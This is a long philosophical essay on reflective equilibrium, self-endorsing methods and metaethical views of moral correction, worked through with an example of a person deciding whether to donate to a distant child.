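The method starts from the judgements a person already has. Rawls admits only "considered" judgements, which people make without hesitation when they are well informed and calm and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer.

Ana's verdict that she may keep her money does not pass this test, because she is better off if it is true. She can get around the problem by asking about a stranger, Ben, who received the same letter. Suppose she is still confident that Ben may keep his money. She now has three considered judgements:

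(J1) Anyone who passes the pond must save the child.

(J2) Ben may keep his money.

(J3) The distant child's life matters as much as the near child's.

To reach a narrow reflective equilibrium, Ana finds principles that fit these judgements while changing the judgements as little as possible. She could say that people must prevent a death when it happens near them and they can prevent it with little sacrifice. This principle fits J1 and J2, and it is consistent with J3, since two lives can matter equally even if Ben has a stronger duty to save one of them. But Ana has only put her existing opinions in order. Rawls described this kind of equilibrium without endorsing it.

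Rawls and Norman Daniels favoured a wide reflective equilibrium, which also takes in rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other subjects. So Ana considers Singer's principle and her friend's suggestion that we owe more to people we encounter in person. To test them, she imagines watching on a screen as a child drowns thousands of miles away. She could save him by pressing a button that opens a sluice, which would cost her as much as the shoes. She judges that she must press it, which counts against the idea that our duty depends on nearness or personal encounter. Next she asks which rule people would choose if they did not know whether they would be Ben or the distant child. (Rawls used a similar device, the original position, to choose principles for a society's institutions.) Finally, she reads that people find distant victims less vivid, which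 might explain why she holds J2 even if it is false. She gives up J2 and accepts Singer's principle.

Another person could start with the same judgements and reach a different conclusion. If Ana had been surer about Ben than about the button, she might have looked for a principle about how many other people could help. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) describe Oona, who compares two theories of economic justice. She could accept a roughly utilitarian theory by giving up her beliefs that hard work deserves a reward and that we should mostly leave people's economic choices alone. Her belief that nobody is responsible for their choices even favours the utilitarian theory. But she is more confident about ethics than about free will, so she adopts a theory closer to Rawls's and adjusts her other beliefs to fit.

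Daniels worried that the extra theories in a wide equilibrium might add nothing. Suppose Ana defends the nearness principle with a theory that duties grow out of shared community life, but believes that theory only because J2 seems right to her. The theory then adds nothing to the support J2 already gives the principle. Daniels therefore requires background theories to rest partly on other grounds. Ana's reading about vividness meets this requirement, because the psychologists did not base their findings on her view of Ben. Michael DePaul considers the requirement unnecessary, because a person who invented background theories to suit her moral judgements would not be following the method anyway.

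### Applying the method to itself

Rawls took part of the idea of reflective equilibrium from Nelson Goodman, who had applied it to logic. Goodman said that we amend a rule of inference if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. He admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was virtuous. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Daniels says that rules of inference and moral principles can both gain justification by cohering with a person's other beliefs after reflection.

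So Ana can weigh the claim "my reactions to single cases are good evidence" along with J1, J2 and J3. She can compare a set of beliefs that includes this claim with one that does not, and keep whichever is more plausible as a whole.

Ana can do the same with parts of reflective equilibrium. Schmidt (2024) argues in *Defining the method of reflective equilibrium* that Rawls's filter on judgements and Daniels's requirement of independent support are both optional. If someone challenged the filter, Rawls could defend it by using a simpler version of the method that admits every judgement. Ana would temporarily readmit her self-interested verdict about her own money, then ask whether a view that excludes such verdicts is more plausible than one that does not.

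Schmidt thinks only four rules are essential. People start from beliefs they actually hold and any hypotheses they think worth considering. They treat every belief as revisable. They look for everything relevant, as far as time allows, and compare whole systems of belief instead of settling each conflict separately. Finally, they adopt the system that is most plausible overall, given how strongly they hold each belief.

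There can't always be a simpler version of these rules to defend them with, so Schmidt accepts that the minimal method must justify itself. He denies that this simply begs the question, because people who apply the method to itself have to consider every relevant criticism, and they may conclude that the method is a bad one. This distinguishes it from a rule like "believe whatever this book says, including about this book", which no criticism could count against. But the test isn't very demanding, because Ana would be using her sense of what is plausible to assess a method that relies on that same sense. If that sense is badly distorted, the distortion that makes the method mislead her may also lead her to approve of it.

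Kenneth Walden goes further in *In Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* (2013), saying in passages that Schmidt quotes that it is a mistake to give any positive description of the method. He says it is what remains of our ordinary thinking when we stop assuming that inquiry has an essential kind of evidence, procedure or goal. Walden thinks that critics who call it navel-gazing, or who say that it overrates coherence, have mistaken it for a theory about what counts as evidence or success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as saying that people should decide during an inquiry what counts as justification, with all the relevant theories in front of them.

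On Walden's account, revising a method is an ordinary part of inquiry, and different inquiries may need different methods. Ana might decide, without first having a general theory of moral evidence, that her reactions are good evidence about what she owes her friends but poor evidence about what she owes distant strangers.

Schmidt agrees with much of this but thinks it rules out too little. He also asks why we may accept Walden's negative claims before an inquiry begins if we may not accept any positive ones. Walden's defenders could reply that the negative claims are open to revision too. This would be consistent, but it would not help Ana choose between two systems of belief that both seem coherent. To choose, she needs to follow some rule, and as Achilles found, adding the rule to her beliefs is not the same as following it.

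### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) respond in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* with a model that a computer can run. In the model, a topic is a fixed set of sentences and their negations, connected by a fixed set of valid arguments. A person's position consists of her commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The model scores each position in three ways.

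*Account* measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. The score falls if the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and also if the theory implies something the person has not accepted. *Systematicity* is higher when a few principles have many implications. *Faithfulness* measures how far the person has kept her initial commitments. She loses points for denying or dropping them but not for adding new ones. The overall score is

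Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

Here are some invented scores for two positions that Ana might take.

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep J2, with a complicated theory | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Give up J2, with Singer's principle | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If the weights are 0.4 for account, 0.4 for systematicity and 0.2 for faithfulness, keeping J2 scores 0.80 and giving it up scores 0.88. If we swap the last two weights, keeping J2 scores 0.90 and giving it up scores 0.82. With these scores, giving up J2 in favour of Singer's principle scores higher exactly when systematicity has more weight than faithfulness.

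In the model, a person revises her theory and her commitments in turn, each time choosing whatever scores best while the other stays the same. She stops when neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and never lowers the score, but it can stop while a higher score is still available. Suppose Ana uses the first set of weights and starts with the complicated theory. If she adopts Singer's principle while still committed to J2, her theory will contradict J2. If this lowers account to 0.5, her score would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.76, which is below the 0.80 she already has. Dropping J2 while keeping the complicated theory would score only 0.52. So she stays at 0.80, although she could reach 0.88 by changing both at once.

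Beisbart and colleagues would not call her stopping point an equilibrium, because they reserve that term for positions that have the highest possible score and whose theory and commitments are consistent with each other. Schmidt avoids the problem differently. He treats going back and forth as a way to explore the options, and thinks people should commit to a change only after comparing whole systems. This matters for changes of method, which often look bad until one has changed the beliefs that depended on the old method.

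The researchers ran the model on a small topic with seven sentences and their negations, starting from four sets of commitments. They report that the model behaves much as philosophers expect reflective equilibrium to behave, and that mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments. They present this as a proof of concept, and it shows that one can state the method consistently, which some critics had doubted. The results don't establish that the method leads to true moral beliefs, and the formula for Z has no term for truth.

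Choosing the weights is a choice of method. Putting more weight on faithfulness means trusting Ana's initial judgements more, which is roughly how Kamm differs from Singer. Ana could add sentences about the proper weights to her topic, but the model would still score those sentences with the weights it already had. She can at least check whether the choice matters. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets of weights all lead to the same best positions, so does every mixture of those sets. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 also favour Singer's principle in Ana's example, so every set of weights between these and the first set does too. If all the weights she finds reasonable led to the same best positions, she could leave the question of weights unsettled.

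Rewarding systematicity is also open to dispute. In *Genealogy and Philosophical Methodology*, Prescott-Couch (2025) discusses "deconstructive genealogies", histories that show where things lack unity. He argues that philosophers who seek equilibrium may impose unity on a domain where systematic understanding is unlikely to be available. For example, Ana's feelings about rescue and about charity might come from two traditions with different purposes. If so, there might be no single principle that explains both J1 and J2, and being unsystematic would be only a minor objection to a view that kept both. Ana could treat such a history as a background theory in a wide equilibrium, but she would then have to let it lower the weight she gives systematicity, which a model with fixed weights does not allow.

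### Starting from monstrous beliefs

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a person whose considered judgements include the claim that people must occasionally kill at random. He is calm, confident and informed about the facts, and has nothing to gain. He could reach reflective equilibrium by making his other beliefs fit this one, but it would still be unreasonable. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the starting judgements need something in their favour besides being held by someone. But if we admit only judgements that are already justified, we have to do most of the interesting work before we apply the method.

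One answer is that such a person would find it hard to keep his belief while reaching a wide equilibrium, because he has to consider every serious argument against it. DePaul stresses that reflection can end in something like a conversion, in which a person gives up even the beliefs he began with, and Rawls treats even firm convictions as only provisional fixed points. This makes a monstrous belief less likely to survive, but it still could, because the killer may find every argument against it unconvincing.

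The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who also feels a faint attraction to equality and liberty. A looser filter on moral judgements might help this person more than a stricter one, because Rawls's filter excludes hesitant judgements, including those that might have led the person to better views. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues for dropping the requirement of confidence, and *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues for dropping Rawls's filter altogether. The latter also contends that a filter strong enough to satisfy the critics would be a separate method of justification.

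Other defenders concede part of the objection. In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun build on Catherine Elgin's work and say that reflective equilibrium takes more than a coherent position. Elgin thinks coherence has to rest on commitments that were tenable to begin with, and that a commitment earns some credit if people have acted on it without suffering for it. But by that test, slaveholders' commitments could earn credit, because slaveholders acted on them for centuries while other people suffered most of the harm.

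Kauppinen and Hirvelä separate two claims. The first is that a moral belief is fully justified only if it coheres with a person's other beliefs. The second is that the right kind of coherence is enough to justify a belief. The killer is a strong counterexample to the second claim if "justified" means likely to be true, but he is not a counterexample to the first. Ana can therefore still treat the conflict between her judgements as a reason to revise something, but she shouldn't take resolving it as proof that she revised the right thing.

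### Whether the method does any work

McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, objects to the method on other grounds. He sees two good reasons to study method in ethics. The first is that people seriously doubt whether moral inquiry can succeed, given how much philosophers disagree and how easily emotion, self-interest and evolution could have distorted our beliefs. The second is that some moral disagreements come from disagreements about method. For instance, giving general principles priority over verdicts on cases helps utilitarians and hurts defenders of complex principles like Kamm's. So a useful account of method should answer the doubts, settle at least some of the disputes about method, and be plausible itself. McPherson argues that Rawls's account fails on all three counts.

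Rawls described reflective equilibrium mainly as a way to study the moral conceptions people hold, and he set aside the question of which conception is correct. If Ana only wants to describe her own moral outlook, it doesn't matter whether her reactions are reliable, but she won't find out whether she must send the money. If she then uses that description to help her find out, the doubts about whether her reactions are reliable matter again.

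Rawls seems to take a position in disputes about method by giving neither verdicts nor principles automatic priority. But Kauppinen and Hirvelä list enough decision points to generate 256 versions of reflective equilibrium, and the formal model can support either of Ana's positions, depending on its weights. Two people who disagree about whether to trust verdicts about single cases can both follow the method and still disagree.

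The best reply is to claim less for the method. Kauppinen and Hirvelä suggest that reflective equilibrium may be best understood as a way of conducting moral inquiry that helps people understand moral questions and justify their convictions to others. Schmidt likewise says that the method shows what a person is entitled to believe given her own beliefs, and that many objections confuse this with the kind of justification that turns a true belief into knowledge. If Ana gives up J2 after considering the button and the psychology of vividness, she can explain to Ben why she changed her mind, and he can say where he disagrees.

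I think this is a good defence of using the method, but making it means conceding McPherson's point about the doubts. Knowing that Ana has organised her moral reactions well will not reassure someone who suspects that they all come from her upbringing.

### Methods that endorse themselves

People use inductive methods to make estimates from evidence, and these can include estimates of how accurate various methods will be. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. He argued that we can fully trust only immodest methods, just as nobody could fully trust a consumer magazine that rated a competitor above itself.

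To see how this works with credences, suppose Ana has a credence of 0.8 that distance matters. We can measure the inaccuracy of any credence x by its squared distance from the truth, which is (1 − x)² if distance matters and x² if it does not. By Ana's lights, the expected inaccuracy of x is

0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x².

Ana expects an inaccuracy of 0.16 from her own credence of 0.8, 0.25 from a credence of 0.5, and 0.20 from complete certainty that distance matters. Her own credence has the lowest expected inaccuracy, and this would be true whatever credence she had. Her friend has a credence of 0.3, so he expects an inaccuracy of 0.21 from his own credence and 0.46 from Ana's. Each of them expects their own credence to be the most accurate, even though at least one of the two credences is far from the truth.

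The result also depends on the measure of accuracy. If inaccuracy is the distance from the truth, Ana expects an inaccuracy of 0.32 from her own credence and only 0.20 from complete certainty. By that measure, she should become certain without any new evidence. Most philosophers would take this as a reason to reject the measure rather than to become certain, but that is again a judgement about method.

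Lewis's requirement allows people to change methods. If Ana's way of reasoning leads her to rate another one as more accurate, she has a reason to switch. She can also lose trust in her reactions while keeping the same rule for updating, as she did in the hierarchical model. But she cannot expect an immodest rule to give her a reason to replace it with a rival. Passing Lewis's test therefore only weakly recommends a method, since a bad method can pass it too.

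In *How to Disagree About How to Disagree* (2010), Adam Elga argues that some rules have to be dogmatic about themselves. He had earlier defended a conciliatory rule, on which people who disagree with an equally good judge should give both opinions equal weight. If Ana's confidence in a claim is 0.8 and that of her friend, an equally good judge, is about 0.3, they should both move to about 0.55. Suppose that her friend and several other equally good judges reject this rule and think people should stick to their own opinions. Ana should then move towards their view of disagreement as well, according to the conciliatory rule. If she moves far enough, the rule requires her to adopt 0.55 and also to accept a rival rule on which she should stay at 0.8, and she cannot do both.

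Elga's solution is to be conciliatory about everything except how to respond to disagreement, and he denies that this exception is arbitrary. A magazine that rates both toasters and magazines gives inconsistent advice if it tells readers to buy toaster A and also to follow a competitor that recommends toaster B. Elga thinks any fundamental rule will be inconsistent in the same way unless it requires people to treat it as correct.

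The argument covers only fundamental rules, which a person does not adopt on the authority of some further rule. Ana's trust in her reactions need not be fundamental. If she trusts them because they have seemed to fit well with her other beliefs, she can stop trusting them when they no longer fit. Her rule for judging fit would be harder to give up, but Elga's argument still allows her to abandon it because of a conclusion she reached by using it. The argument rules out only following a rule while it requires her to follow a conflicting one. A magazine could announce, without contradicting itself, that it will publish no more ratings and that readers should turn to its competitor. Similarly, if Ana used reflective equilibrium and concluded that it was a bad method, she could stop using it.

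Elga's argument also does not show which rules deserve to be fundamental. An astrologer can exempt astrology from criticism and still be consistent. David Christensen has resisted Elga's conclusion. He suggests that a correct rule might sometimes require people to doubt it, in which case they could not meet every ideal of rationality at once. Tarsney's externalism is meant to avoid this kind of situation. I find Christensen's view easier to accept for an ordinary person reading experts who disagree than for Tarsney's ideal reasoner.

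Michael Titelbaum's *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015) defends the seemingly stricter thesis that it is never rational to have a false belief about what rationality requires, unless the mistake comes from not knowing the facts of one's situation. The argument relies on the principle that nobody can rationally hold an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Suppose the evidence about order effects requires Ana to trust her reactions less, but she could also rationally believe that rationality forbids this. Then she could be rational while trusting them less and believing that rationality forbids her to. The principle rules out that combination, so the belief cannot be rational. Titelbaum extends the result from this special case to all false beliefs about what is rational.

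His thesis allows Ana to move rationally from a mistaken view of rationality to a correct one, but not from a correct view to a mistaken one, however many experts urge her to. This is little help to someone who doesn't know which view is correct. The thesis also implies that anyone who corrects such a mistake was irrational until then, even if she had reasoned carefully from what her teachers told her. Critics like Maria Lasonen-Aarnio avoid these consequences by rejecting the principle that it is irrational to hold an attitude one believes to be irrational.

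Titelbaum's thesis also applies only to Ana's claims about rationality, such as "I may ignore evidence that my reactions are inaccurate". Most of what she has considered changing concerns her accuracy, such as the claim "My reactions are right 90 per cent of the time". She could be rational and still wrong about that, so the thesis leaves her free to revise such claims in either direction as the evidence comes in.

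### Keeping every level open

In *Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski tries to do without any exempt rule. His post is about designing artificial agents that learn human values, but he starts from a regress of doubts much like Tarsney's. Whenever we think we have listed everything that bears on what an agent should do, someone can reasonably question how to use the list. Demski concludes that an agent should learn at every level of this regress and hold no belief dogmatically at any level.

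Demski denies that good reasoners must always update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula behind conditionalisation. He holds that the process by which an agent changes its mind can also change its view of what makes such a process legitimate. The agent still need not trust every belief it later comes to hold. For example, a person can trust the conclusions they would reach by careful reflection but not the beliefs they would have after a blow to the head.

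One worry is that an agent able to revise every level would need a further level from which to do it. Demski responds with a comparison from mathematics. Adding one to the infinite ordinal ω, which marks a position in a sequence, gives a larger ordinal, ω + 1, but adding one to the infinite cardinal ℵ₀, which measures the size of a collection, gives ℵ₀ again. He wants a framework that is like ℵ₀ in this respect, one that already includes its own oversight, so that reviewing it requires no further level. He does not claim to have built one.

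A commenter called Bunthut objected that any such framework would still be a formal system with assumptions, and so could not revise everything. Bunthut argued that a system that could revise anything would be limited only by what is physically possible, and nothing would make it rational. Demski replied that a programmable computer also has a rigid structure, but that this structure places very few restrictions on the programs it can run. He contrasted this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting data by considering every possible program and favouring the short ones. Solomonoff induction can learn a huge variety of patterns, but it cannot learn that Bayes' rule is a bad way to choose among programs. Demski wants something between Solomonoff induction and a bare computer.

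The reply shows that some fixed structures constrain a reasoner much less than others. But a computer can run both good and bad programs, so the reply doesn't answer the part of Bunthut's objection about rationality. If an agent replaces one way of reasoning with another, something has to make the replacement count as better. In Demski's proposal, people provide much of this by pointing out flaws in the agent's reasoning and commenting on how it responds. He also grants that the framework would need some assumptions about rationality. Ana's friends and critics can do something similar for her, but she has to decide which of them to listen to.

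Demski similarly objects that theories on which coherence justifies beliefs usually rely on a fixed definition of coherence, which is then the one thing nobody can revise. The objection applies to the formal model of reflective equilibrium, which has a fixed formula for Z. It applies less clearly to Walden, who leaves the standard of success open, or to Schmidt, whose rule about overall plausibility can in principle be revised.

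Someone who cannot revise a rule may still be able to examine it. Demski quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between exempting an assumption from further scrutiny and examining it with all of one's present intelligence, even though that intelligence depends on the assumption. Ana can do the latter by spending one evening testing her reactions against principles, and another testing the principles against arguments about how people come to find principles obvious. She may never find a rule that is safe from later revision, but she doesn't need to replace all her rules at once.

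## What makes a revision a correction, on different views of moral truth

Suppose Ana gives up her verdict that Ben may keep his money and accepts Singer's principle. She would like to say that she has corrected a mistake, not just changed her mind. Whether she can say so depends on what she could have been wrong about. Philosophers disagree about this in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

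### Moral truth as something to find

Moral realists hold that the claim that distance lessens a duty to help is true or false, whatever Ana or anyone else thinks. On this view, her revision is a correction if her old verdict was false. Methods of moral reasoning are ways of finding the truth, and better methods lead to it more often. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, gives the example of a watch. It makes sense to charge its battery and have its mechanism cleaned, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows.

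Ana's hierarchical model fits realism well, because a reliable judge needs something to be right about. Under realism, Ana might call either a truer belief or better reasoning a correction, and she could gain one without the other. A blow to the head could leave her with a true belief about distance without improving her reasoning. She could also switch to a better method and, through bad luck, end up further from the truth.

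Realists have difficulty explaining how anyone could tell whether a revision is a correction. Ana has no known moral truths to test her reactions against, and some philosophers suspect that evolution shaped those reactions independently of any moral facts.

### Moral truth as the outcome of a procedure

Constructivists hold that some procedure makes moral claims true. One candidate is the test Ana has already tried, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. On this view, Ana must give the money if people choosing this way would pick a rule that requires it, and no further fact makes it true that she must. If the time in Enoch's example were likewise whatever his watch showed, charging the battery could not make the watch more accurate.

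Constructivists can still recognise ordinary mistakes. If Ana imagined choosing without knowing her own circumstances, but let herself remember that she lives in a rich country, she applied the procedure badly, and redoing it properly is a correction.

A change in the procedure itself is harder to classify. In Rawls's version, the people choosing all belong to one society. If only Ana's fellow citizens take part, nobody represents the distant child, and the group has little reason to adopt a demanding duty to foreigners. If everyone alive takes part, the group has a much stronger reason to adopt it. Suppose Ana switches from the first version to the second. If "right" just means "what the first group would choose", she is now answering a different question and has not corrected her earlier answer. Similarly, counting votes from a neighbouring country would not reveal an error in an election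 result.

A constructivist could reply that both versions are attempts to say what is fair, and that leaving out the child is unfair, so Ana's change is a correction. But then fairness is the standard for judging procedures, and we can ask what makes claims about fairness true. If another procedure makes them true, the same question arises about that procedure. If no procedure does, the constructivist needs a different account of at least one moral truth.

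### Revision as a change of attitude

Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements are desires or similar attitudes, not beliefs. Most are expressivists, who explain the meaning of a moral sentence by the attitude it expresses. On this view, when Ana says that Ben must pay, she expresses something like opposition to his keeping the money. When she adds that she used to be wrong, she also expresses opposition to her earlier attitude. An expressivist can therefore talk about correction much as a realist does, but has more trouble explaining what Ana was doing while she was unsure.

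MacAskill and colleagues argue that an account of moral uncertainty has to distinguish how certain a person is of a moral claim from how much importance the claim gives to something. Ana might be almost certain that breaking her promise to her niece would be a minor wrong, and much less certain that ignoring the letter would be a grave one. But a desire seems to have only one strength, which can represent importance or certainty but not both. Nor can certainty be measured by how firmly an attitude resists new information, since someone whose strong opinions change with every newspaper she reads may be very certain each time.

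James Lenman suggests that when Ana wonders whether keeping the money is wrong, she is wondering whether an improved version of herself would disapprove. Her certainty is her degree of belief that the improved Ana would disapprove, and importance is the strength of that disapproval. The account must describe the improved Ana in non-moral terms, such as "clever and fully informed", to avoid being circular. MacAskill and his co-authors object that this leaves only a factual question about what the improved Ana would think. The real Ana could be sure of the answer and still doubt whether the improved Ana's approval makes anything right. Leaving out that doubt is a serious gap in Ana's case, because a doubt about whom to trust on moral questions is a doubt about method.

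Michael Ridge tries to fill the gap by making certainty also depend on how strongly a person wants to do what her ideal adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. Suppose Ana's desire to do this has a strength of 6 and her other desires average 3, for a ratio of 2. She then falls in love, and the average rises to 4. The ratio falls to 1.5, so on Ridge's account she has become less certain about morality, although she has had no new thoughts about it. Using absolute strength would avoid this, but then a depression that weakened all her desires would also make her less certain.

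On Sepielli's proposal, to think an act wrong is to be *for* blaming people who do it. The degree to which Ana is for blaming reflects her certainty, and the amount of blame reflects how important she thinks the wrong is, so she can be weakly for blaming someone severely. But everyone is fully certain that an act is either wrong or not wrong, so the proposal implies that everyone is fully for "blaming or not blaming". Anyone slightly unsure whether promise-breaking is wrong must then prefer "blaming or not blaming" to blaming. MacAskill and colleagues find this as absurd as preferring "being happy or not being happy" to being happy. They add that a utilitarian could be certain that murder is wrong and still be against blaming murderers, because she thinks blame does more harm than good.

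They do not claim that every expressivist account must fail. Their objections don't challenge the idea that revising a value is changing an attitude. But Ana's calculations used credences that obey the rules of probability, and an expressivist who wants to use such credences still has to explain what they measure.

### What Ana would value after ideal reflection

Lenman's improved Ana is more central to another theory, idealising subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable relative to Ana if, and because, she would value it after some ideal process of reflection. The process might give her all the relevant information, make her imagine it vividly and remove her inconsistencies. The word "because" separates this view from realism, since a realist could agree that an ideal Ana would get everything right but would say that she was recognising values that were already there.

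The view is attractive to people who doubt that values exist independently of us but think we can be mistaken about them. Enoch argues that the view cannot accommodate both ideas. Subjectivists have an obvious reason to treat people's actual desires as authoritative, but those desires are often plainly bad guides. Idealised desires are better guides, but the natural reason for idealising anything is that it helps us track a truth that does not depend on the idealisation. Giving plausible answers is not enough to justify idealisation, because many theories could be adjusted to give them. The fact that we already treat informed reactions as more authoritative does not justify it either. Enoch thinks we do so because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that information helps us track independent facts about value.

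Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies to Enoch on behalf of subjectivists about well-being. He thinks information matters because it helps people understand what they are choosing. Someone testing which ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tries them. She does this to get a more accurate sense of what each flavour is like, and nobody needs to know beforehand which one she ought to prefer. Sobel also points out that Enoch exempts theories that openly set out to revise our ordinary idea of value, and that many well-known subjectivists offered their theories as revisions of this kind. Enoch was not persuaded and published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

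Sobel's reply works well where a person does not know what an option is like. If Ana has never pictured the distant child, doing so might show her what her money would do. One could still say that the ice-cream test tracks which flavour the taster would enjoy. A bigger limitation is that Ana's conflict would remain even if she knew everything about both children. She would still have to choose between Singer's principle and her verdict about Ben, and knowing more about the options does not settle which should give way.

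### Choosing an idealisation

Carlsmith (2021) makes this point in *On the limits of idealized values*. Two of his examples closely resemble Ana's case. Denny is inclined to buy a grand piano instead of giving $10,000 to a malaria charity, but would donate if he imagined more vividly what it means to save lives. Giovanni has Ana's original conflict, with a suit instead of shoes, and if he had to give up one of his beliefs, he would give up the belief that the two cases do not differ morally.

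Suppose Ana resembles both men. One idealisation makes her imagine the distant child vividly, and she decides to pay. Another makes her beliefs consistent while changing her intuitions as little as possible, and she concludes that the cases do differ, so she is permitted to keep the money. Using both does not settle the matter, because the result may depend on which comes first. To call one of these the ideal process, she has to decide how much weight to give vivid feeling and her settled intuitions, and that decision already expresses what she values.

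Carlsmith considers three ways out. The first is to look for a process that is best whatever Ana's attitudes are. Full information is the strongest candidate, since someone who has it has nothing left to learn. But a being who knew everything might have a mind the size of a galaxy and values that Ana could not begin to understand. Information can also change people in ways they now reject. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. After reading it, Ana would think she had come to see the truth, but now she would call it brainwashing. A realist could say that one of these opinions is correct, but a subjectivist has no independent truth to appeal to.

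Information also doesn't settle how to weigh a simple principle against an intuition. Carlsmith asks why the weights that help us find the truth in physics, where we can check the answers, should apply where there is no truth to find.

A second solution is to use the process of reflection that Ana endorses now. But she may endorse more than one, and this solution would also treat her opinions about reflection as infallible while leaving all her other opinions open to correction. If she discovered that her favourite process would make her stop caring about her niece, she might reasonably conclude that the process was flawed.

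Finally, Ana could use the process she would endorse after ideal reflection, but she would need to know which reflection counts as ideal. Many processes would lead her to endorse them if she used them. Somebody brainwashed into maximising the number of paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing, since it led to the pursuit of paperclips. Adding checks would not end the search either. If ten copies of Ana thought for a thousand years and approved every step, she could still ask why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

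Carlsmith allows that many idealisations might converge, or agree on enough. Few idealised versions of Ana are likely to devote themselves to eating bricks, so she can call that a mistake without choosing among the versions. Where they disagree, he thinks she must partly create her values instead of discovering them. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is only another fact for him to respond to.

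This gives Ana back some authority over her values, but it makes correction harder to understand. If her choice creates the standard, that choice cannot fail to meet it. Carlsmith admits that he has not worked out how such choices avoid being arbitrary. It may be better to say that "correct" does not apply to them, as it arguably does not apply to a taste for pineapple.

### Replacing the idea of moral uncertainty

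If idealised values may not be fully determinate, "Ana is uncertain about distance" could describe several conditions. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor proposes replacing "moral uncertainty" with three narrower terms.

Ana may be *deferring to moral reflection*. If so, she treats her present leanings as provisional and gives authority to what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. She is uncertain what she would value then.

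She may also have *under-defined values*, in which case nothing about her determines a unique answer. Suppose she went through ideal reflection a hundred times, reading things in a slightly different order each time, and 60 runs ended with the view that distance matters. She could then have a credence of 0.6 that the next run would end that way, but not that distance matters to her idealised self, because there is no single idealised self whose opinion she could be unsure of. Averaging the two views might be a sensible way to deal with her indecision, but she would not be doing it because she was ignorant of the answer.

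Gloor's third term is *metaethical uncertainty*, which here means uncertainty about whether moral realism is true. Some people respond to it by acting as though realism were true, because they think their actions matter less if it is false.

To show how many decisions deference requires, Gloor imagines a mansion by a lake with a superintelligent adviser and the means to run experiments on simulated copies of oneself. Ana could find out what she would think if she had read Kamm before Singer. But she would have to decide whether to reflect alone and risk loneliness, or in company and risk wanting to please people. The outside world would be paused, and without the urgency of a drowning child to rescue, she might form different values. Gloor asks why Ana would be competent to make all these decisions in advance but not to form some moral convictions now. Gloor concludes that no single degree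 of deference is right for everyone.

This also affects the bet on realism. Gloor compares moral views to mountains. A person surrounded by fog cannot tell whether there is one mountain or several, and has good reason to keep looking. A person who clearly sees several and is drawn to none also loses nothing by looking further. But someone who has already committed to one could lose something she cares about if she reopened the question. According to Gloor, that loss would be as serious as missing the moral truth, because she is motivated by helping people, and that motivation doesn't depend on whether everyone else would come to agree.

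The argument depends on Gloor's definition of realism, which is roughly that philosophically sophisticated reasoners would converge on one view. A realist who thinks everyone could converge on a falsehood would reject that definition, and might also reject the claim that Ana has as much to lose as to gain. Gloor treats that kind of realism separately, and argues elsewhere against betting on it.

A commenter asked how it could be safe to form convictions when better arguments may still turn up. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than great confidence that one will not change one's mind, together with a sense of its importance, and that people with convictions can still listen. On this account convictions are less dangerous, but they also look much like high credences.

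An online post, *Three kinds of moral uncertainty*, divides moral uncertainty differently. Descriptive uncertainty is about how to describe the values a person already has. Epistemic uncertainty is about whether she would change them if she knew more. In the post's example, people who want to jail anyone who eats five-sided fruit might change their minds if they learned that eating it is harmless and makes people happier. Intrinsic uncertainty is a conflict between basic values that no further facts would settle.

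The first two kinds fit Gloor's deference to reflection, because a wiser and better informed Ana could resolve both. Intrinsic uncertainty is closest to under-defined values. The post's author describes working to prevent human extinction while part of them feels that extinction would at least end suffering. One commenter called such cases unfinished computations, because models of the brain predict that one side will eventually win. The author replied that a person can act and remain torn. That seems right, which is a reason not to treat whatever Ana eventually does as proof of what she valued all along.

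Unlike Gloor's division, the post's has no category for doubt about realism. When a commenter pointed out that many people take moral uncertainty to be uncertainty about which moral theory is true, the author replied that one would first have to explain what it means for a moral theory to be true. That is reasonable, but Ana might also be unsure of the explanation. Neither division has a separate category for doubt about method. Descriptive uncertainty applies only if she has values to describe, and epistemic uncertainty applies only if she can recognise which new information should change them.

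### What Ana can say without choosing a view

The line between values and methods is sharpest for realists, because they treat what is true and how to find it out as separate matters. Constructivists can draw the line clearly while they hold a procedure fixed, but changing the procedure may change which values are correct. On Lenman's kind of expressivism, Ana can learn what her improved self would approve of, but taking that self as her guide is an attitude, just as valuing something is. The line is most blurred for idealising subjectivists, if Carlsmith is right that Ana's values help determine which idealisation counts.

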